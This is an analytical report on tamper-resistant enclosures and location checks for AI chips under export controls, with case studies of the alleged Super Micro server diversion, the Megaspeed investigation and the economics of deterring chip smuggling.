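| Result of tampering | What the verifier learns from a distance | Can the owner still use the chip? |
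|---|---|---|
| Marks on the enclosure | Nothing | Yes |
| Erased device key | The chip can no longer sign its replies | Yes, unless the chip needs the key to run |
| Destroyed chip | The chip stops replying | No |

Erasing the key keeps the chip's reports trustworthy, but a smuggler may be able to use the chip without them. The enclosure could destroy the chip by discharging capacitors into it, and engineers could add these capacitors to existing designs. Manufacturers could also build in thousands of microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip, but they would have to plan for the fuses when designing it. A more experimental option is a reactive material on the chip's surface that burns through critical parts.

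The chip could also calculate its key from measurements of the enclosure, so that damage to the wall changes the measurements and the key is lost. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this method needs no battery and works while the power is off. The calculation can take seconds, however, so Petrie and Aarne suggest adding active sensors, which can respond in milliseconds.

Losing the key would disable the chip only if the chip needed it to decrypt something essential, such as its firmware (its built-in control software). But if a single employee of the manufacturer leaked an unencrypted copy of the firmware, every disabled chip might become usable again.

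### Cooling, repairs and false alarms

An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to pass through the wall, which creates openings for an attacker. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip, or using a closed liquid loop inside the enclosure to pass heat to a second loop outside.

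The enclosure should ideally stay closed after assembly, but data-centre hardware often fails. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, nearly nine a day. It attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues.

Larger enclosures are easier to design because they do not have to fit closely around each chip, but a part inside is more likely to fail. Avellar and Grunewald's figure for chip replacements was about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, an enclosure with eight chips has about a 17 per cent chance of at least one chip failure in five years, while one with 72 chips has an 80 per cent chance. If the larger enclosure could work with up to four dead chips, the chance of needing to open it would fall to about 2 per cent. These figures cover only chip failures, but cables, pumps and power supplies also fail.

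Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare but do not estimate how often they would occur. Suppose each of 20,000 enclosures has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of destroying its chip by mistake. On average, 20 chips would be lost each year, or $600,000 worth at $30,000 each. A broken cooling system or a saboteur might set off many temperature sensors at once. When a tamper-indicating enclosure gives a false alarm, somebody has to inspect it, but the chip still works.

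### Retrofitting, time and cost

Petrie and Aarne favour starting with the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. A replacement card could contain the guarantee processor, so outside engineers might be able to add it to existing servers. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary. But a part added later is easier to separate from the chip, and cloud companies that have built custom networks might find them costly to replace.

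Building the guarantee processor into the chip would be more secure but would take longer to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for the most advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work.

The memory should also be inside the enclosure. If it were outside, the chip would have to encrypt everything it stored there, which by one rough estimate would take about 11 per cent of an H100's computing power. Encrypting only the data sent to the wider network would take about 0.5 per cent.

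For a first version built by outside engineers, they estimate the following work.

| Part | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-indicating enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a review of existing ones | 12–44 |
| Accurate record of what the chips compute | About 24 |
| Automatic checks against the rules | 14 or more |

The parts add up to 52 to 92 person-years of work, or somewhat more, before integration. They put the budget for such an effort at $10 million to $100 million, and think deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts are easy to integrate. The estimate covers only a tamper-indicating enclosure. They would treat a tamper-responding enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state as a separate project, perhaps for governments with access to classified research.

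They do not estimate the cost of each finished device. Their rough guess is that data-centre owners would tolerate total costs rising by 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation and 20 per cent with strong political support. On a $30,000 chip, 5 per cent would be $1,500.

### What exists in 2026

Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years, then retrofitted to existing chips. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed a tamper-resistant GPU module among its suggested projects and repeated an estimate that protection against state attackers would take 18 months to four years. Ansari put flexHEG in his "requires R&D" category in April.

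Several groups have built parts of such a system. By April 2025 there was a flexHEG prototype that monitored a chip's power use in detail. On PL Network, a directory of technology projects, one team reports that it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware. A company called TamperSec develops enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment notice by jonathan h. A proposal at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) was described as ready for immediate use. These are the developers' own descriptions, and none mentions an independent attempt to break in.

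Encryption between chips has advanced further. In early 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing did not support work spread over several GPUs. In January 2026, the company announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. This protects data in transit, but the chips must decrypt the data to compute with it. For this reason, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for tamper protection around the computing cores as well as the parts that store keys, though it does not prescribe a mechanism.

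Companies that want to protect their models from thieves may pay for some of the development of tamper-responding enclosures. But these companies will also guard the building and report a break-in, while an owner who wants to escape a training limit or an export rule has a reason to defeat the enclosure. An enclosure that is good enough for the companies may therefore be too weak for a verifier.

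### Enclosures that wait for an inspector

IAEA enclosures mostly leave evidence of tampering for an inspector to find. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) reviews designs from Sandia and elsewhere. The IAEA powder-coats its equipment cabinets, which makes repairs easier to see. One of its cameras has an anodised aluminium housing, on which cuts are visible because the surface layer looks different from the metal beneath. An inspector can also wrap a container in layers of printed plastic film, photograph the pattern and check it against the photograph at the next visit.

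These methods need no power and can be cheap, but everyday work in a plant may scratch the surface, and inspectors cannot easily examine the back or underside of a large container. A chip enclosure would be easier to examine because it is small. The verifier could also help choose its design, whereas nuclear operators own the drums and casks that inspectors have to vouch for.

Other enclosures record an intrusion electronically. For example, a light sensor inside a dark box can detect when someone opens the box. The box is dark again once the intruder closes it, so the sensor must keep a record that the intruder cannot erase. Smartt and Gastelum note that such sensors need power, which may rule them out where inspections are far apart.

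The IAEA's electronic seal, EOSS, goes a step further and erases its own keys, but it only has to preserve reliable evidence until an inspector comes. A chip enclosure may have to go years without inspection, including time in a warehouse or on a ship, and still detect and respond to an attack. Its designers would also have to decide what happens when the battery runs down. If the enclosure then destroyed the chip, owners would lose working hardware, but if it did nothing, an attacker could wait for the battery to run down before opening it.

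If inspectors can visit, a simpler enclosure may be enough. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting nuclear seals and cameras for use in data centres. These would need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. Specialists have defeated some older seals, but doing so secretly on a large share of a data centre's chips would probably be difficult. Ansari argues that AI agreements should aim for tamper-indicating hardware like the IAEA's instead of trying to make hardware tamper-proof.

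That argument works best for a treaty that gives inspectors access. Under export controls, the people who would act on the marks left on an opened enclosure might never see them. The Chip Security Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require location checks that need physical changes to the chips, so it does not fill this gap with stronger hardware.

### What hardware security modules show

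Some companies already sell tamper-responding computers. A hardware security module stores secret keys and uses them on request, for example to authorise a bank payment, without releasing them. These modules can be certified at one of four levels under FIPS 140, a US government standard. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale that were certified at the highest level, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model.

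The modules show that a small tamper-responding enclosure can be a practical product. They are weaker evidence that one could protect an AI chip from its owner. *AI Security Priorities* points out that the standard was not explicitly written with state attackers in mind. Petrie and Aarne think such attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate because the makers publish little about their defences.

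A bank that buys a module also wants the protection to work and can keep strangers away from it. An AI chip needs far more cooling and exchanges far more data than the electronics in these modules, so engineers could not simply put it in an existing one.

### Four things that decide how hard an attack is

How well an enclosure resists tampering by its owner depends largely on how long the owner can work on it unobserved, how many spare units are available for practice, how skilled the laboratory attacking it is, and whether breaking into one unit gives access to all the others.

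Someone who attacks an IAEA seal has to finish and hide the damage before the next inspection. The owner of an exported chip may have years, and does not need to hide anything if no inspector is coming. Petrie and Aarne suggest reducing this time by having each device frequently send a signal that all is well, so that the verifier can investigate any device that misses one. Like a location check, this fails if a smuggler never connects the chip.

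An owner of 20,000 chips can afford to destroy some while practicing how to get past the enclosure. At the usual failure rate, about 90 would need replacing in a year. If the owner destroyed another 90 in practice and reported them as failures, the reported failure rate would only double. At $30,000 each, those extra chips would cost $2.7 million. The manufacturer could make this harder to hide by requiring customers to return failed chips.

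The skill available for an attack depends on the attacker. A company deceiving its own government would have to rely on a few trusted employees, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Petrie and Aarne think a state might assign hundreds of people to a secret effort, or thousands if it openly broke an agreement.

A state might also help design the hardware and leave a hidden weakness in it. To counter this, the designers could publish the guarantee processor's design and let each side check randomly chosen chips against it. They could also put processors from three different manufacturers in each enclosure and use the result that at least two of them produce.

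The last variable depends mainly on the design. If every chip has its own key, extracting one key lets the owner impersonate only that chip. But a software flaw or a stolen copy of the keys that approve updates might compromise all of them without anyone opening an enclosure. The attacker's goal matters too, because stealing an AI model may take only one compromised chip, while escaping a limit on training may take thousands.

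A different design tries to make attacking each chip laborious, even for someone who already knows how. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each able to disable part of it. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari notes that these blocks would be exposed across the chip's surface. In his view, flexHEG's single guarantee processor is easier to shield, but an attacker who defeats it has defeated the whole system.

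### The cost of opening 20,000 chips

The cost of repeating an attack on each chip can matter more than the cost of developing it. Suppose, for illustration, that an owner spends $5 million to find a way into the enclosure, after which each chip costs $500 to open. For 20,000 chips, the total is $15 million, or $750 each, which is 2.5 per cent of the price of a $30,000 chip. If the design instead forces the owner to spend $10,000 on every chip, the total is $200 million, a third of what the chips cost.

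| Chips opened | Average cost with $5 million first, then $500 a chip | Average cost at $10,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,500 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $5,500 | $10,000 |
| 20,000 | $750 | $10,000 |

A large research cost therefore deters a small smuggler much more than it deters a state with many chips. The attack with the $5 million research cost becomes the cheaper of the two at a little over 500 chips.

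If the enclosure destroyed the chip, failed attempts would raise the owner's costs. Suppose one attempt in five fails. To get 20,000 working chips, the owner would have to attack 25,000 and lose 5,000, worth $150 million. With $17.5 million for the attack itself, each opened chip would cost about $8,400, even though an attempt still costs only $500. An owner who could use the chip without the key would not suffer this loss if the enclosure only erased the key.

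### Raising the cost per chip

Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that researchers with physical access have broken the attestation of current server hardware. A verifier should therefore not rely on a signature alone when the chip's owner has a reason to cheat. Tee and Happel note that confidential computing on GPUs was not designed to resist advanced physical attacks, so these results do not show that a purpose-built enclosure would fail.

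Defenders of hardware controls reply that the protection need not be perfect. Petrie and Aarne want getting round it to be not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. A tamper-responding enclosure makes each attempt slower and riskier. Unique keys mean that the owner has to repeat the work on every chip, and spot checks mean that each enclosure must also be repaired well enough to deceive an inspector.

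Spot checks work particularly well against large-scale tampering. Suppose the owner has opened all 20,000 enclosures and repaired them so skilfully that an inspector would recognise only one in ten as tampered with. A random check of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one. If the owner had opened only 200, the chance would be about 3 per cent. Both figures assume that the repairs vary in quality, because inspectors would never detect the tampering if the repair method left no trace.

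Some checks could take place outside the data centre. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, owners would bring randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or trade office, where a technician could also examine the enclosures. This would make tamper-indicating enclosures useful even where inspectors have no right of entry. Bringing in the chips would be much less practical if one enclosure held a whole rack.

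No one knows whether these measures bring the cost closer to $500 or $10,000 a chip. Independent specialists could find out by trying to open a large batch of finished enclosures and recording the time, equipment and chips used. Petrie and Aarne recommend attack tests by outsiders even for the simpler tamper-indicating design. The Commerce Department would need similar figures for the study required by the Chip Security Act, which covers the cost of defeating chip protections at scale.

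## Smuggled AI servers and the incentives behind them

Prosecutors in the best-known American smuggling case say the smugglers used false leases, unmarked boxes and thousands of fake servers. The checks in force were mostly visits and paperwork, so nobody had to extract a device key or open a protective enclosure, and more tamper-resistant chips would not have helped much.

### The Super Micro case

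Super Micro Computer is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the company with conspiring to send its servers to China without a licence. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The company is not a defendant and argues that the three deceived it.

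According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and delivered them through Taiwan. The buyer then had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025. At $540,000 a server, the price in the Taiwanese case above, that is about 940 servers, or about 7,500 chips if each server held eight.

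Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not prove the alleged amounts or the case against Liaw and Chang. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

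Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to a December 2024 report cited in Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). As the buyer's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises allegations that Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

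*Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (Scannell, 2026) reports that during one audit, Sun allegedly sent photographs and videos of fake servers to an auditor who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the buyer paid for. The smugglers set out fake servers for another Super Micro audit in August 2025 and reused some of them when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect in December.

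### When an alarm could have come

The earliest opportunity to stop the shipments was before the servers left Taiwan. The compliance team had already noticed something odd, but people with an interest in the sales could overrule it. An outside auditor who asked the landlord about the leases might have stopped the shipments without any new technology.

An audit in August could still have exposed the scheme. The fake servers did not work, so they would have failed a device-key check. If nine in ten servers were fakes, an auditor who tested just two at random would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. But by then the servers from the spring had been gone for about three months.

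A location check could have given a faster warning if each server had a deadline for its first reply. With a deadline of 30 days after delivery, servers that left for China by mid-May would have missed it by mid-June at the latest, about two months before the audit. The buyer could have said that the servers were still in boxes, waiting for space in a data centre. The verifier would then have had to visit quickly and ask the buyer to switch some of them on.

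Even that alarm would have come too late for the servers already in China, but it could have stopped later sales, since the customer kept ordering. If the $2.5 billion had been spread evenly over two years, the customer would have bought about another $100 million worth of servers for each month of delay.

Of the four measures, only a seal might have raised an alarm before the servers reached China, and only if it could report remotely. A broken ordinary seal would have proved little, since the buyer was entitled to open its own purchases. Super Micro could have shipped the servers in strong crates with electronic seals, on condition that an auditor watched the buyer open them at the data centre. Opening the crates early to repack the servers would have triggered an alarm the same day. But the smugglers might still have cut through the crates, or blocked the signal and blamed a poor connection.

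Usage reports would have been the slowest way to detect the smuggling. A server still in its box has no usage to report, and one running offline in China could not send its reports. The verifier would have noticed only that the server was not communicating, which a location check would have revealed anyway.

Some of the evidence came from ordinary surveillance cameras, which recorded people moving labels onto the fake servers. The cameras did not prevent the smuggling, but a verifier with live access to cameras at the warehouse could have seen the real servers leave.

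### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power, including to the Chinese company Alibaba. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, estimates that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. This is nearly twice the value of the purchases in the Super Micro case, but nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any of the hardware.

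In 2024, an American official visiting a data centre in Malaysia found Nvidia equipment still in its packaging, according to Expansión's *Crónica de una renuncia* (2026). The worry was that Megaspeed would send the chips on to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that officials also noticed that Megaspeed's imports did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centres.

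Comparing a company's chip imports with its data centres' power supply is a rough form of material accountancy. An Nvidia B200 uses up to 1,200 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 12 megawatts for the chips alone. If the importer's only data centre had a 5-megawatt supply, it could run no more than about 4,200 of them at full power, and an auditor could ask where the rest were. This method does not depend on controls built into the chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A gap would not prove smuggling, since a company may buy chips before its building is ready.

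Boxes in storage are also much easier to seal than working server racks, because they need no cooling or repairs. The official could have recorded the serial numbers, sealed the boxes and come back a month later. Missing boxes would have been strong evidence of diversion, though that evidence would have come too late to recover the chips. If the chips were running in Malaysia, signed location and usage reports could have helped Megaspeed prove it.

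The US investigation of Megaspeed was slow. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singapore's police. The department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. The Commerce and Justice departments announced no criminal charges in their joint statement that month. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

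Singapore's investigation shows why these cases are hard to close. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that the police found insufficient evidence that a former Megaspeed executive had made inaccurate declarations about server purchases. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. To learn whether servers had left Malaysia, the police needed records from other countries. They repeatedly asked the United States for help getting information from Super Micro, and say they received little.

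In March 2025, Singapore's law minister said, "We have no visibility beyond our borders" (CNA, *Probe on Nvidia exports*). The IAEA can compare one state's reported shipments with another's receipts, but no international body does this for chips.

### Small shipments and university purchases

C4ADS also found a trade on a much smaller scale. In export records from 2023 to 2025, it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, half the price of one server in the Taiwanese case.

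C4ADS found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips came through little-known suppliers as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. No court has tested the documents behind these findings, and C4ADS describes the pathways only as likely.

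A data-centre audit would probably miss such sales, since a reseller with a few chips may not have a data centre. A registry with a reply deadline would cover them, but someone would have to investigate each chip that missed the deadline, and a $30,000 chip may not justify a flight to Hanoi. Looking for patterns, such as one reseller whose chips never reply, would be cheaper. The procurement records helped because the buyers published them without expecting an investigator to read them. If American researchers routinely search these records, the buyers may stop naming the chips.

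### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody has a reliable total. The published figures count different things over different periods.

| Evidence | Period | Value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer | Three months | $1 billion | Nvidia chips that reached China through Southeast Asia |
| Super Micro indictment | Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million | Servers allegedly diverted by one group |
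| C4ADS, trade records | 2023–2025 | $13.4 million | 50 shipments |
| C4ADS, Chinese government records | July 2025 to January 2026 | $1.7 million | 56 chips |

These amounts should not be added together, because the first may include some of the others. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that documents named explicitly. A researcher told Transformer that a single shipment can contain from a handful of chips to 10,000.

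To study the buyers, Reuters searched more than 150 Chinese documents and found projects worth over $3 billion that depended on restricted Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. But that total includes buildings and electricity, and some projects were still only planned.

Nvidia has played down the problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", which is hard to maintain after Sun's guilty plea. The company's later position, that known diversion is insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity, is more defensible. But diversion could be small in total and still matter, because a buyer can concentrate smuggled chips in one project. A US rule of November 2026 requires a licence to give a Chinese company remote use of more than about 750 Nvidia H100s.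 The servers allegedly diverted in the spring of 2025 may have held ten times as many chips.

Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Nvidia also argues smuggled servers are of limited use because they receive no official support or software updates. This may lower the price buyers will pay, but it evidently has not stopped them from buying.

### What each party risks

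A state under safeguards has signed an agreement and will still exist when the inspectors return. If they catch it breaking the agreement, it has to answer to governments with which it trades and negotiates. North Korea showed that a state may accept these consequences and openly defy the inspectors, but it could not escape the consequences by closing down and reopening under another name, as a company can.

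A reseller can do that. Its owners want profit, and they can take the money out before anyone investigates. In a separate Singapore case, prosecutors accuse two cloud company executives of a $250 million fraud, saying they falsely promised server suppliers not to pass the servers on. One of the men had received a dividend of at least $10 million and the other a bonus of at least $1 million from a company implicated in the case, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore fraud case* (2025). An anonymous tip-off started the investigation, which supports the argument for paying attention to whistleblowers.

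The threat of prison changes the incentives for individuals, because owners cannot pass a prison sentence on to a shell company. Conspiring to violate US export controls carries up to 20 years in prison. The threat is much weaker for people who stay in countries that will not arrest them.

People inside the supplier may also gain from not looking closely. About one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025 came from the alleged front company, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). A compliance officer who stops such a customer's orders needs strong support from senior managers, and in this case prosecutors have charged one of those managers.

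The buyer in China has the least to lose from exposure. It never agreed to American rules and may have its own government's support. If investigators expose its supplier, the buyer keeps the chips and can look for another.

Transit countries have mixed interests. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it prosecutes companies that lie about where their goods are going. Under the new US rule, the Commerce Department could impose import restrictions on a country that tolerates evasion, which gives governments in the region a stronger reason to look for smuggling.

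### When smuggling stops paying

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the penalty matters. Suppose a reseller gains $10 million if its shipment goes undetected and loses $20 million if the authorities catch it. If *p* is the chance of detection, its expected profit in millions of dollars is:

expected profit = 10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p

The profit falls to zero when *p* is 10 ÷ (10 + 20), or one third. More generally, smuggling stops paying when the chance of detection exceeds:

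gain ÷ (gain + loss)

If the reseller is a shell company with only $1 million to lose, the threshold rises to 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent.

This assumes that detection comes early enough to deprive the smuggler of the gain. If the owners have already paid themselves the $10 million and can keep it, the authorities can threaten only the penalty. To deter smuggling, the chance of detection must then exceed the gain divided by the penalty.

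| Loss if caught | Detection needed if the smuggler forfeits the gain | Detection needed if the smuggler keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 33% | 50% |
| $10 million | 50% | 100% |
| $5 million | 67% | Even certain detection is not enough |
| $1 million | 91% | Even certain detection is not enough |

An owner who keeps a $10 million gain and loses a $1 million shell company is still $9 million ahead. A late alarm may therefore deter almost nobody, even if it identifies the culprit with certainty.

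The detection rate also has to reflect everything that can go wrong with a check. If an audit samples enough chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a diversion, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the smuggler has bribed the auditor, the real chance of detection is 47.5 per cent. That would deter the reseller with $20 million at stake if it had to forfeit the gain, but not the shell company. Checking more chips could raise the figure to 50 per cent at most, so money would be better spent on a more independent auditor.

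Governments can also raise the loss. For example, a seller could require a $9 million deposit from an unknown customer and return it once the chips had responded to location checks for a year. With the shell company's own $1 million, the loss would be $10 million and the threshold would drop from 91 to 50 per cent. Honest start-ups would object, with some reason, to tying up so much money.

All these figures are illustrative and based on the assumption that smugglers care only about average profit. Some will fear prison more than this assumption implies, and others will be sure they won't be caught.

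### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia does not need to smuggle them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia as the United States tightened its controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but apparently they could rent time on them there. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models this way, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Every chip in such a data centre could pass its location checks while a Chinese company used it remotely.

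Control of the chips can also change without the chips moving. In 2024, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, which pledged its whole business as collateral. If the Malaysian company had defaulted, a Chinese-owned lender might have gained a claim on the chips. The Commerce Department blacklisted the Alibaba subsidiary along with Megaspeed. Alibaba denies diverting restricted chips and says it will challenge the decision.

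The Commerce Department addressed renting in an interim rule issued on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 5,000 units. The threshold therefore equals about 2,400 A100s, or about 750 of the faster H100s.

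With 16-bit numbers, 12 million units correspond to 750,000 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a customer just under the limit could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days and would need about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

A customer might try to rent just under 12 million units from each of several providers. The rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share computing resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so data centers that split a single training run should count towards one total. But a provider may not know what its customer is doing elsewhere, and separate projects might never appear together in anyone's records.

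Suppliers must ask who the data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the rule took effect on the day it was issued, the deadline is 17 February 2027.

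Enforcing this rule requires evidence about customers, and a signed usage report would not show who paid for the work. Billing records would be more useful, although a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary that hid its ownership. An auditor would need both, since the usage report could reveal large jobs missing from the bills.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Commerce had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to its export regulations, and that it supported a bill to extend its authority. If the rule survives, it could make smuggling more attractive. Chinese companies had less reason to pay smugglers' prices while renting was easy and apparently legal. Closing that option would raise the gain in the deterrence calculation, so stopping a reseller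 would require a higher chance of detection.

### Licensed sales and Chinese chips

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to Chinese buyers if the US government received a 25 per cent fee. A buyer who can get an H200 legally has less reason to smuggle one, so smugglers may shift to the faster Blackwell chips. This would reduce the demands on the location check, but only because the United States had decided to let China have more computing power.

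China can also make its own AI chips, which contain no American device key and will not respond to a landmark server. Transformer reported in 2025 that Chinese manufacturers aimed to triple their output of AI chips the following year. Its sources still considered Nvidia's Blackwell chips far better than anything China could make, and expected demand for smuggled chips to continue. As Chinese chips improve, a location check on American ones will cover a smaller share of the computing power it is meant to limit. Strict checks might speed this up if foreign customers prefer not to own a chip that reports to an American company.

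The IAEA has less of this problem in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, because the agreement also covers uranium that the state has mined and enriched itself. The state could still hide some of that uranium, as the undeclared sites in Iran suggest, but using it would violate the agreement. By contrast, a Chinese company that trains a model on Chinese chips breaks no American export rule on AI chips.
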